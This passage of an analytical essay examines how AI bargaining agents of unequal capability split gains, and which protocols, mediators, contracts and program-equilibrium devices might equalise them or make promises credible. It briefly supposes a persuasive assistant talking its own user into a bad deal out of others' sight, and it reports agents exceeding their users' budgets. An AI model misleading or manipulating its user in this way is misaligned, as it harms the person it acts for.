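| GPT-4.1 | 81% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 86% |
| Business students | 87% | – |

The scaffold cut the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 21 percentage points to 11, and no model using it did significantly worse than the students. The scaffold also helped weaker models when different models bargained against each other. Baidu's ERNIE-4.5, for example, rose from 12th to 7th in the multi-issue exercises. GPT-5 had little to gain because it was already close to the maximum. But the extra text confused some models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy in calculating a deal's value fell from 80% to 57%.

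Bargaining strength involves more than one ability, as Claude Opus 4.5's results show. It beat Haiku in Project Deal and was among the leaders in *PieArena* when different models negotiated over several issues. But when two copies of it negotiated with each other, they left a fifth of the available surplus unclaimed, more than the students did.

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested more than 30 models in over 5,000 games, in which groups of up to ten agents divided a set of items, negotiated a treaty or decided which public projects to fund. They measured capability mainly by a model's score on LMArena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. More capable agents achieved a larger total for the group, but they also took more from weaker agents.

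Judging whether an agent takes too much requires a standard of fairness. A Princeton senior thesis with the same title (2026) describes the standards used in this work. For items and treaties, it compares each agent's result with the share that Nash's rule would give. For public projects, it uses Lindahl cost sharing, under which people pay in proportion to how much they value a project. By such standards, Zhang and colleagues found that play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of then-leading models. A user who switches to a more capable agent may therefore make someone else worse off, even though the group has more to share.

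Differences in capability did the least damage in treaty bargaining, which is encouraging because a collective agreement is more like a treaty than like a division of items. But the thesis found stronger signs of exploitation in treaty bargaining and item division than in the funding game, where the agents mainly struggled to coordinate when money was scarce, so treaty bargaining looks less reassuring than the first finding suggests. The two findings may be about different things, since a treaty could limit how fast exploitation grows without keeping it low.

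More capable agents don't always get better deals. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* found that in the most competitive games, results no longer rose or fell steadily with capability, and letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that newer, better models don't negotiate better, which seems to conflict with the results for the broader set of models in the Princeton work. A narrower finding in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, by Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), may explain part of the disagreement. Agents that were told what the other side wanted understood it early and accurately, but didn't reliably use it to make better offers. A model can therefore get much better at understanding its opponent while its results barely change.

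Liang and Xu's agents lost surplus in another way, by taking too long to agree. They reached agreement in 99% of negotiations and captured 95% of the possible surplus, not counting losses from delay. But they took about three rounds on average, when an ideal pair would have needed about 1.25, and the delay destroyed 21–34% of the possible surplus.

### Errors by the weaker agent

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over electronics, cars and houses. The seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had a budget that the researchers varied from well below that cost to above the retail price. They told the agents to reject any deal below the wholesale cost or over the budget.

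To measure the cost of a weak agent, the researchers first used DeepSeek-R1 on both sides, then replaced one side with a weaker model. Weak buyers paid 1–2% more than DeepSeek-R1 had, and weak sellers received 7–14% less. Those percentages refer to the sale price, so a seller's profit falls by a larger percentage. If a dealer buys a car for $25,000 and would normally sell it for $30,000, a price 14% lower cuts the profit from $5,000 to $800.

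Many losses came from agents' own mistakes rather than from a stronger opponent. The small model Qwen2.5-7B went over its budget in 12% of negotiations as a buyer and sold below cost in 8% as a seller. GPT-3.5 did each in about 6%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone, and whose agent agreed to pay $900 because this was a discount on the usual $1,000. Other buyer agents told the seller their budget when asked, then accepted a price above the list price. Agents with large budgets also bargained less, and their discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller than those of agents with the tightest budgets.

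Stronger models generally made fewer such errors, but o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, both went over budget in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. A simple program that blocks any payment above the budget would prevent all of these overruns, but it wouldn't make the model better at bargaining.

A strong opponent can also provoke errors. In the 200 listings where Bergemann and colleagues made a sensible deal impossible, sellers facing an o3 buyer agreed to a loss-making sale 11.5% of the time when they ran on GPT-4.1, 9.5% of the time when they ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and never when they ran on o3. These mistakes were rare against other buyers. Testing a weak agent only against weak opponents would therefore make it look safer than it is.

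The size of these losses depends on the experiment. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, o3 was the best haggler but closed fewer deals than average, whereas in the Yale simulations it closed the most. Bergemann and colleagues gave their agents detailed advice on strategy and a separate tool for making binding offers, while Zhu, Sun and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions simple. GPT-3.5 and the small Qwen models are long out of date, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of today's cheap assistants.

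### If everyone had a better model

As all models improve, they should make fewer errors, and the differences in how much surplus they find should shrink. An agent that already finds 96% of the possible surplus can improve by only four percentage points, while one that finds 75% can improve by 25.

The division of the surplus, by contrast, depends on how the two sides' agents compare. In Project Deal, upgrading the seller's agent from Haiku to Opus raised the price by $2.68, and upgrading the buyer's lowered it by $2.45. If these effects add up, as Anthropic's calculation assumed, upgrading both raises the price by only 23 cents. Yet each side gets a better price by upgrading, whether or not the other does. Both might therefore pay for a more expensive assistant and trade at almost the same price as before, though they may still benefit if the better models find them more deals.

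Buyers and sellers don't always get equal shares when they use the same model, either. In the Yale simulations, buyers got 48.5% of the surplus when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself, but only 32.3% when o3 did. The seller always named the first price, and o3 used that advantage much better. So if models improve generally, the gap between users could close while the gap between buyers and sellers widens, unless the protocol changes who goes first.

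Weaker models might catch up through training in negotiation, without improving in general. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small open models to imitate negotiations by a larger one, which roughly doubled their share of the surplus but made them close fewer deals. Further training by trial and error against GPT-4.1 brought the deal rate back up but lost some of the gain in surplus, partly because the reward didn't distinguish sensible refusals from bad acceptances. Better rewards might produce cheap assistants that both close deals and get a good share, but the owners of expensive models could use the same training.

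Whether the gap between stronger and weaker assistants closes depends on which ones improve. If free assistants catch up with the best ones, users of both should get similar terms. But if every model improves by the same amount, weaker assistants will make fewer mistakes and may get their users more than they do today, though still the smaller share. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) likewise concludes that greater general capability won't by itself guarantee rational and fair outcomes.

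Almost all of this evidence comes from negotiations between two agents. The Princeton thesis includes preliminary experiments with larger groups, in which a capable agent's advantage could persist and sometimes grow. This was partly due to coalitions and partly due to focal points, which are outcomes that a group settles on because they stand out. A weak assistant can't block a deal if the rest of the group can agree without it.

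## Can a protocol put stronger and weaker agents on an equal footing?

Stronger models win larger shares mostly by haggling better, and a stricter protocol could leave less room for this skill. Nisan's tax story doesn't explain how its protocol puts all assistants on an equal footing, but four features might help:

- The protocol ignores identity, so an offer has the same effect whoever makes it.
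- The protocol is strategy-proof, meaning that no party can gain by misreporting what it wants.
- Each party can secure a minimum, whatever the others do.
- One common system bargains for everyone, using the preferences that people report to it.

### A rule that ignores who is bargaining

Suppose a seller has a spare concert ticket that is worth nothing to her unless she sells it. Its value to the buyer is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. The seller tells a computer the least she would accept, and the buyer tells it the most he would pay. If his figure is at least as high as hers, he gets the ticket at a price halfway between the two.

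This rule treats both sides alike. If both are honest, the seller reports 0 and the buyer reports his value v, so the price is v/2. Each gains 0.25 on average.

Now suppose the seller's assistant is shrewd and asks for some price a instead of 0. The sale goes ahead only if v is at least a, and the price is (a + v)/2. The seller's average gain is then

(1 + 2a − 3a²)/4.

This is largest when a = 1/3, which gives her 0.33 on average and leaves an honest buyer with 0.11. A third of the possible sales fall through, so the total falls from 0.50 to 0.44. A shrewd buyer can do even more damage to an honest seller by bidding 0, which gets him the ticket for nothing and the whole 0.50.

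Ignoring identity therefore isn't enough. The computer doesn't know which side has the better assistant, and the better assistant wins anyway.

A protocol could also rewrite every message in the same plain style, in case stronger assistants are more persuasive. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) suggests that this would change little. In the study, one agent asked another for money, and rewriting the request left the outcomes equivalent. But the agents only divided a fictional sum, and the one asking wasn't allowed to deceive, so wording may matter more elsewhere.

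### A price that nobody can influence

The shrewd seller gains because her report affects the price. If the price is always 1/2, she and the buyer can each only accept or refuse. Neither gains by lying, so the rule is strategy-proof. But the buyer now refuses whenever the ticket is worth less than 1/2 to him, which is half the time.

| Rule | Behaviour | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain | Total |
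|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway price | Both honest | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Halfway price | Shrewd seller, honest buyer | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Halfway price | Honest seller, shrewd buyer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Any | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Fixed price of 1/3 | Any | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

At a price of 1/2, the honest buyer is hardly better off than he was against the shrewd seller, and the total gain is much lower. A price of 1/3 works better. It leads to the same sales as the shrewd seller's asking price, but the two sides share the gains equally.

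Could a cleverer rule make honesty the best policy without losing any sales? In this example it could, because everyone knows that the seller's cost is 0. A fixed price of 0 leads to a sale every time, though the buyer then gets everything. If the seller's cost is private too, even this way out disappears. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when the possible costs and values overlap, no rule can do all of the following:

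- make honesty each side's best response to an honest partner;
- leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part;
- manage without outside money;
- complete every sale in which the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

Suppose the seller's cost is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. To complete every worthwhile sale, an outsider would have to pay in at least 1/6 on average, which is as much as the two sides together gain from trading. Without that money, the best rule completes a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. It misses 44% of worthwhile sales but only 16% of the surplus, because the missed sales are the least valuable ones. A fixed price of 1/2 loses 25% of the surplus, which is a fairly modest additional loss for a rule that gives neither side any advantage from being shrewd.

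More may be lost in more complicated deals. *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017) shows that the impossibility returns, even at fixed prices, when the parties trade several units or several kinds of goods.

When a group chooses among three or more texts, some members may gain by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, cited in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026), implies that, in general, no reasonable voting rule can prevent this unless one person dictates the choice. A majority vote between two texts avoids the problem, but then a shrewd assistant will try to influence which two texts reach the vote.

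### School places in Boston

Boston's public schools are a real example of shrewd and honest families facing the same rule. From 1999 to 2005, the city assigned more than 75,000 pupils using a procedure now called the Boston mechanism. Families ranked schools, and the city filled as many places as it could from first choices before looking at anyone's second choice. A child who missed out on a popular first choice could then find the second choice already full.

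*Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) gives an example that works roughly as follows. Three schools, Oak, Elm and Ash, have one place each. Finn's parents honestly rank Oak first, Elm second and Ash last. Finn has the highest priority at Elm and the lowest at Oak. Dana and Eli both want Elm most, and Eli has priority over Dana there. Dana's parents realize she would lose to Eli, so they list Oak first, and she gets it ahead of Finn. Eli lists Elm first and gets it. Elm is full by the time the city considers Finn's second choice, so he ends up at Ash.

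In 2005, Boston switched to deferred acceptance, under which schools accept students only provisionally. When Oak rejects Finn, he applies to his second choice, Elm, and takes Eli's place there because Finn has higher priority. Eli then moves to his own second choice, Ash. Listing a popular school first no longer hurts a family's chance at its second choice, so every family's best strategy is to rank schools honestly.

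Some parents had learned to strategise well under the old system. The West Zone Parents Group, with about 180 members, advised families to put a less popular school first, or to follow a popular first choice with a safe second one. But nearly 20% of pupils listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two, and 27% of those pupils got no place at any school on their list (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006, *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*). Officials argued that a strategy-proof system "levels the playing field" for parents who don't strategise or who do it badly.

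Pathak and Sönmez largely confirm this. If the shrewd families settle on the outcome that suits them best, each does at least as well under the old rule as under deferred acceptance. A family that learns to strategise also gains, but this never helps the families who already knew how. That would explain why the leader of the parents' group asked the city to keep the old rule and give parents more information instead.

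The new rule's strategy-proofness removed the reward for skill, but it didn't necessarily make every honest family better off. Under the old rule, some honest families gained places at the expense of other honest families. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) shows that in large school systems where many children share the same priority, many honest families can prefer the old rule and many shrewd ones can prefer the new one.

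### Do AI agents recognise a safe rule?

A strategy-proof rule protects people only if their assistants report their preferences truthfully. An assistant that misreports them, though lying can't help under such a rule, can still lose its user a sale or a school place.

The results for matching problems, such as assigning school places, are fairly encouraging. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* Under deferred acceptance, the agents reported their true preferences about 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people in a similar experiment. Under the Boston mechanism, the agents often lied, and those that lied tended to get better places. AI assistants would make a manipulable rule more dangerous, because they can find strategies that took Boston's parents years of meetings to develop.

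But agents didn't play every strategy-proof rule equally well. Under another such rule, top trading cycles, Gemini usually told the truth only 70–90% of the time. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth. One model did so in all 30 trials. Another did so in only one, but its bids were close and the right bidder still won every time.

Simpler rules can narrow the gap between models. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested four models in auctions with three bidders, each given a value between 0 and 49. In the sealed-bid version, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding above or below their true value. Claude 3.5 Haiku bid 0.5 too low on average, while the open model Gemma 3 27B bid 5.3 too low. The researchers then replaced the sealed bid with a rising price and asked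 each agent only whether to stay in. The largest average error among the four models fell to 1.2, and Gemma's fell to 0.3.

With a rising price, an agent doesn't have to reason about what others might bid. It can't lose money by staying in while the price is below what the item is worth to it, and it gains nothing by dropping out early. A short explanation also helped agents in a school-matching game. When they were told that a rejection just sends their application to the next school, the average error in their rankings fell from 4.2% to 0.2%. Advice to plan ahead or think about what opponents believe made play worse overall.

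The researchers chose these old models because they still made mistakes. More capable models already bid close to their true values, so simple rules mostly help people with weak assistants. An agreement among thousands of assistants would probably include many cheap ones, so its designers should plan for them.

### A guaranteed minimum

Another approach leaves some agents shrewder than others but limits how much harm the shrewder ones can do. In *Robust Resource Allocation via Competitive Subsidies*, Lin, Fikioris and colleagues study a resource that several parties share over many rounds without payment, such as a telescope that research labs use on different nights.

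Suppose ten labs share a telescope for 1,000 nights. Each starts with 100 credits, which have no other use. Every night, each lab either asks for the telescope or doesn't, and a computer picks one at random from those that ask. If k labs asked, the winner pays

(8/3) × k/(k + 1)

credits. A lab that asks alone pays 1.33 credits, and one with a single rival pays 1.78. When a lab runs out of credits, it can't ask again.

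A lab only needs to ask on the nights that are among the best tenth for its work. Over many nights, it is then sure to get about 62.5% of the value it would have had from its 100 favourite nights, even if the other nine labs conspire against it. This is because they have to spend credits to crowd it out, and the price rises with the number of labs asking.

No protocol could guarantee much more. If each of many labs needs the telescope on only a few random nights, some nights nobody will need it and other nights several labs will. Even a perfectly informed organiser could then deliver only about 63% of what the labs would ideally get.

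A shrewd lab may still get more than a simple one, so the minimum doesn't put them on an equal footing. Setting prices slightly higher reduces the incentive to use a cleverer strategy. If the labs have equal shares and all follow the simple strategy, none can then gain more than a negligible amount by switching. However, the higher prices also lower the minimum from 62.5% to about 61%.

The guarantee holds only if there are many rounds and a lab's needs each night don't depend on its earlier needs. A fishing fleet that shares the best grounds week after week might come close enough to these conditions. A tax treaty wouldn't, because countries sign it once and have no later rounds in which to make up for a bad result.

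### One system that bargains for everyone

If everyone hands their preferences to the same system, nobody has a better negotiator than anyone else, but people can still gain an advantage by misreporting their preferences. The computer that sold the concert ticket was such a system, and the shrewd seller beat it by misreporting her cost.

Myerson and Satterthwaite explain a way around this, called the revelation principle. The system works out how a shrewd negotiator would exaggerate in each person's position, then exaggerates that way for them. Suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the price is again halfway between the ask and the bid. When both sides are shrewd, in one stable outcome a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12.

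A common system could apply these formulas for both agents, so that the weaker one bargains as shrewdly as the stronger. If the seller truthfully reports a cost of 0.20 and the buyer a value of 0.80, the system converts these into an asking price of 0.38 and a bid of 0.62, and completes the sale at 0.50. Neither agent could expect to do better by lying, because the formulas already adjust each report in that agent's favor by as much as is worthwhile.

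The method still loses the 16% of the surplus that no rule can save in this example. It also depends on a correct estimate of how costs and values vary. If the system assumes that most buyers are rich when most are poor, a strong assistant may notice and find a profitable lie. A fixed price keeps people honest without such an estimate, though whoever sets it needs one to choose a sensible price.

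For a collective agreement, the common system would be a mediator, and its operator would have a lot of power. Equal treatment would depend on whether outsiders could check that the mediator applied the same rule to everyone.

### Would people with weaker assistants refuse?

The assistant in the tax story argues that people with weaker assistants would never accept an unequal protocol. This argument holds only if four things are true.

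People have to notice the disadvantage, but users with the weaker model in Anthropic's markets didn't seem to, and many families in Boston evidently didn't understand how their rankings could hurt them. However, judging a protocol may be easier than bargaining well under it. A consumer group could check once whether a rule is strategy-proof and publish the answer for everyone, including people with the weakest assistants.

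They also have to be able to refuse. An honest buyer who knows that the seller is shrewd still expects to gain 0.11 under the halfway rule, and gains nothing by walking away. Unless refusing leads to a better offer, he should accept the unequal protocol. Boston's families had even less choice, since their children had to go to school.

People with weak assistants have bargaining power only if the others need their agreement. In the tax story, 90% of each bracket must sign, so a group with weak assistants can block the deal if it makes up more than a tenth of the bracket. Suppose a bracket has a million taxpayers, 300,000 of them with weak assistants. More than 100,000 would have to refuse together, and each would prefer that others take the risk of wrecking the deal. They would therefore need a collective agreement to refuse, and their assistants are the least able to organise one.

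Finally, the stronger party has to be willing to accept the alternative. The shrewd seller of the ticket would do worse under a fixed price of 1/2 than under the halfway rule, but she would still get 0.25, which is better than no sale. If she believed that the buyer would otherwise walk away, she would agree to the fixed price. But she can also threaten to walk away unless the buyer accepts the halfway rule. The outcome then depends on whose threat is more believable, and a stronger assistant might win that contest too.

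The argument is more convincing if whoever runs the negotiation needs broad participation. The tax authority in the story needs signatures from every bracket, including those where few people can afford a good assistant, so it has a reason to choose a protocol they will trust. Boston's rule changed in a similar way. Economists showed how it hurt honest families, and the School Committee replaced it even though those families hadn't walked out and a group that had learned to use the rule objected.

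### Where a stronger assistant still helps

Even a perfect protocol governs only the talks themselves, and someone has to choose its rules before they begin. In the ticket example, the seller would do best with a fixed price of 1/2 and the buyer with a price of 0. Neither can manipulate the price once it is set, so a capable assistant would put its effort into influencing whoever sets it.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *The Poisoned Apple Effect*, describe an especially indirect way to do this. They used data from games between 13 language models to simulate a regulator who chooses the rules of a market. The possible rules differed in what the agents knew about each other, whether they could send messages and how long talks could last. Two users, Alice and Bob, then each picked a model to bargain for them.

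In one case, the regulator picked the rules that led to the most equal result, with 0.49 for Alice and 0.50 for Bob. Alice then released a new model that either of them could use. She would have used it under the existing rules, making the result less equal, so the regulator switched to rules under which neither of them wanted it. Alice then got 0.52 and Bob got 0.46. She gained from releasing a model that nobody used, because its availability changed the regulator's choice.

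Across more than 50,000 simulations, adding a new model often helped one user and hurt the other, and in about a third of those cases nobody used the new model. Keeping the old rules made the result worse by the regulator's own measure in roughly 40% of cases, so it isn't a reliable defence. An organiser might do better to close the list of permitted models before choosing the rules, but Shapira and colleagues didn't test this, and it would shut out new models that could have helped everyone.

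Under a strategy-proof rule, an assistant does best by reporting what its user wants, but it still has to find out what that is. Suppose the ticket has a fixed price of 1/2. An assistant that knows the ticket's value to its user buys only when that value is above 1/2, and gains 0.125 on average. An assistant that doesn't know the value can only buy every time or never, and gains nothing on average either way.

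A protocol also can't equalize the agents' outside options. If a stronger assistant finds another buyer who would pay 0.60 for the ticket, the seller can turn down the fixed price of 0.50, while a seller with a weaker assistant never learns of the better offer. Agents don't always make good use of such advantages. In *LLM Rationalis?*, sellers with poor alternatives and little time still opened very high, and OpenAI's o4-mini conceded most as a buyer when it held the advantage. Better models may use their leverage more effectively.

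The protocol also doesn't cover what an assistant tells its own user. A persuasive assistant can convince its user to hold out for better terms or to accept a good deal that looks strange. It could also talk the user into a bad deal, and the other parties would never see that conversation.

### The same model for everyone

Perhaps the simplest remedy is to give everyone the same assistant. Using different models of similar capability might not be enough, because the company behind a model also affects how the gains are split. Liang and Xu found that a model's bargaining power depended on which model it faced, so an organiser could not use a single ranking to identify evenly matched assistants.

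People choosing their own models might not choose the ones that are best for the group. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that a mediator should step in earlier, when people pick their agents. In an invented example, two parties negotiating a contract can each use an expensive model or a cheap one. The second party can also buy a tool that looks up market prices, which helps it take a larger share. Both choose the cheap model and the second party buys the tool, so each gets a payoff of 3.90. With expensive models and no tool, they would have got 3.91 and 4.23.

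If the platform bans the tool, both parties still choose cheap models, but the total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, with 4.62 going to the first party and 3.85 to the second. Without the ban, the two parties got equal amounts, so a mediator that aims for the largest total can't be relied on to produce equal footing as well.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also used real bargaining results from 13 older models. Restricting both sides to Google's Gemini models raised their combined gain by about 11%, but only after the researchers excluded one outdated Gemini model. With that model available, the two sides could end up worse off than with no restriction. Recommending a pair of models and offering vouchers if both sides followed the recommendation raised their combined gain by nearly 30%. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original gain, and people could still choose other models.

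Using the same model wouldn't put everyone on an equal footing. Some people would write better instructions, share more useful records or pay for more computing time. Buyers and sellers can also get unequal results from the same model, as happened when o3 bargained with itself. And if everyone depends on one developer, a single mistake or hidden bias could affect them all at once.

It would also be hard to enforce. A user could ask a stronger model what to say and pass the answer to the official assistant as their own preferences. This would give the shrewd seller an advantage again under the halfway rule, but not under a strategy-proof rule, where the stronger model could give no better advice than to tell the truth.

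*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two milder proposals, which are to give everyone a basic assistant and to issue credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar capability. Sorting agents by capability could work for selling bicycles, but an agreement that needs 90% of the population has to include both strong and weak assistants. A basic assistant is more promising, especially with a simple strategy-proof protocol, because it would then only have to understand its user well and report accurately what they want, without having to haggle as well as the best models.

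## What would make an assistant's promise believable?

Equal footing doesn't help if the other side can sign a deal and then break it. In the tax deal, a taxpayer who pays honestly while the others cheat would have been better off not signing. The lottery for free places has the same weakness, because it only works if the losers can't back out after the draw.

A signature could give the other parties three kinds of assurance. Two of them appear in *April 15, 2040*, and ordinary contracts rely on the other:

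- **Evidence now.** The assistant attaches a signed copy of this year's tax return, which others can inspect before the deal takes effect.
- **A penalty later.** Anyone who breaks the deal has to pay for it.
- **A proof about future behaviour.** The assistant's signature is an "airtight proof" that it will never break the agreement.

Evidence is the easiest to provide, because nobody has to predict anything. But an attached tax return covers only one year and shows only what the taxpayer declared. If a plumber leaves out $20,000 of cash income, the return looks just like an honest one from a plumber who earned less. Most large agreements are also about future events, such as a fishing fleet's catch next year, for which there are no records to attach.

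### Fines

Suppose two skippers share a bay. If both keep to a quota, each earns 3. If only one overfishes, that skipper earns 5 and the other earns 0. If both overfish, each earns 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each skipper earns more by overfishing, whatever the other does. So both overfish and earn 1 instead of 3.

Now they sign a contract under which anyone who overfishes pays the other skipper 3. If both overfish, the two fines cancel out.

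| A skipper's choice | Earnings if the other keeps to the quota | Earnings if the other overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the quota, no contract | 3 | 0 |
| Overfish, no contract | 5 | 1 |
| Keep to the quota, with the fine | 3 | 3 |
| Overfish, with the fine | 2 | 1 |

With the fine, each skipper does better by keeping to the quota, whatever the other does. Neither has to trust the other, and any fine above 2 would have the same effect.

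This assumes that every breach is detected. Otherwise, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection has to exceed 2. A fine of 3 then works only if more than two-thirds of breaches are detected. If one in ten is detected, the fine has to be above 20, which a skipper who earns 3 may be unable to pay. Depositing money in advance would help with collecting the fine but not with detecting the breach. The tax authority in Nisan's story can't detect AI-assisted fraud and may soon be too weak to collect anything.

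In theory, contracts can do better than this example suggests. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let software agents agree to binding payments that depend on what happens. They proved that if the agents can observe everything and have a rich enough choice of contracts, every stable outcome is the best one for the group. But rich contracts take work to write. According to *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), a contract that prescribes actions may need terms for every combination of actions in every situation. Ten boats with two choices each have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

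### Mediators that act for their users

The skippers could instead let a mediator decide for them. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) studied mediators that follow a rule announced in advance and act only for people who ask them to. Suppose the mediator controls the boat of each skipper who delegates to it. If both delegate, it keeps both boats within the quota. If only one does, it overfishes on that skipper's behalf.

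| A skipper's choice | Other delegates | Other keeps to the quota alone | Other overfishes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Keep to the quota alone | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Overfish alone | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Delegating is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the other skipper delegates too. It requires no fines or court.

However, a skipper who expects the other to overfish earns 1 either way and has no reason to delegate, so both may go on overfishing. The mediator must also control what happens. For example, a tax mediator would have to file every return itself and prevent taxpayers from filing different ones.

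With a thousand boats, such a mediator has the same weakness as a threshold agreement. If everyone has to delegate, one absentee is enough to break the deal. If only 900 have to, everyone would rather be among the hundred who don't.

### How well AI agents use these devices

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested whether language models can use such devices. They chose four games in which selfish play hurts everyone:

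- the prisoner's dilemma;
- a game in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common good;
- a trust game, in which one player can invest and the other can share the proceeds or keep them;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the lower one earns a bonus, so each wants to undercut the other.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and had every combination of models play. The models made more than 50,000 decisions in all.

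They played without any device and with each of four kinds. Under *repetition*, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under *reputation*, each player got new partners every round and saw their records. A more detailed version also showed the records of those partners' earlier partners. Under *mediation* and *contracts*, every player drafted a proposal, the players voted, and they played the game under the winning draft.

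In the table below, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more. The researchers couldn't run the simulation for reputation because their method needs separate results for each match-up.

| Device | Average score | Score after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
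| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, simple record | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, detailed record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a device, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Only GPT-4o often cooperated, and it died out once users could switch assistants. With a device, switching raised cooperation almost to the maximum. This is good news for collective agreements, because competition between assistants need not reduce cooperation if promises hold.

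The differences between the devices are surprising because all four can support cooperation in theory. Tewolde and colleagues proved that if every player prefers some outcome to a stable outcome of the original game, each device can also make the preferred outcome stable. For repetition and reputation, another round has to be likely enough, and the proof for reputation uses the detailed record. But the theorem doesn't rule out bad outcomes, since everyone defecting remains stable under all four devices.

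In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that some devices are easier to understand than others. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator, a model only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, a model has to work out what a partner's history means. Under reputation, the models' reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions 58% of the time, and the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history.

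Contracts beat mediation mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even to a good mediator. After users switched away from these models, contracts and mediation did equally well. Contracts may therefore work better when an agreement includes many weak assistants. In the trust game, though, the contracts most models drafted made cooperation a stable choice only 50–67% of the time.

A contract in *CoopEval* took effect only if every player accepted it. This condition matters because, as Tewolde and colleagues recount, Jackson and Wilkie showed in 2005 that the prisoner's dilemma stays unsolved if each player can only promise payments separately.

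Tewolde describes the ranking as a starting point, since a different version of reputation might do better. The games also had only two or three players. The bigger limitation for the tax deal is that the experiment's software enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's rule. The results suggest that AI agents would make good use of believable promises, but the researchers didn't have to work out how to make them believable.

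### Programs that read each other

Without a court or a trusted mediator, the parties could show each other how their agents work. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who submit computer programs that can read each other before they act. Suppose both skippers let a program steer their boats, and both submit one that keeps to the quota if the other program is identical to it and otherwise overfishes. Both earn 3. A skipper who submits anything else faces a boat that overfishes, and earns at most 1. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the same program appeared earlier in work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

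Tennenholtz also proved that, with any number of players, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could limit them to. These outcomes can be very lopsided, so the method can enforce unfair deals as well as fair ones.

This only works if the programs match exactly. One extra space makes two programs different, and assistants from two companies would never match. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed a program that doesn't need an exact match. With a small probability, say 10%, it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs simulate each other simulating each other, but the 10% chance ends the chain after about ten steps on average, and both cooperate. A skipper who always overfishes against this program earns 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 on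 average, less than the 3 earned when both cooperate.

With three players, each simulation has to simulate two others unless it stops at random. If the chance of stopping is 10%, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the number keeps growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) calls the result a hydra. With a thousand players, each simulation would start about 900 new ones on average.

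Other programs look for a proof. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), a program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit such a program as long as its logic proves only true statements. It is less obvious that two of them would ever cooperate, since each seems to be waiting for the other. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 resolves this:

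1. Let C be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If a proof of C existed, both programs would find it and cooperate, so C would be true.
3. The programs' own logic can establish step 2. It can therefore prove the sentence "if C is provable, then C is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove such a sentence can also prove C itself.
5. So a proof of C exists. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

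Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the argument to programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

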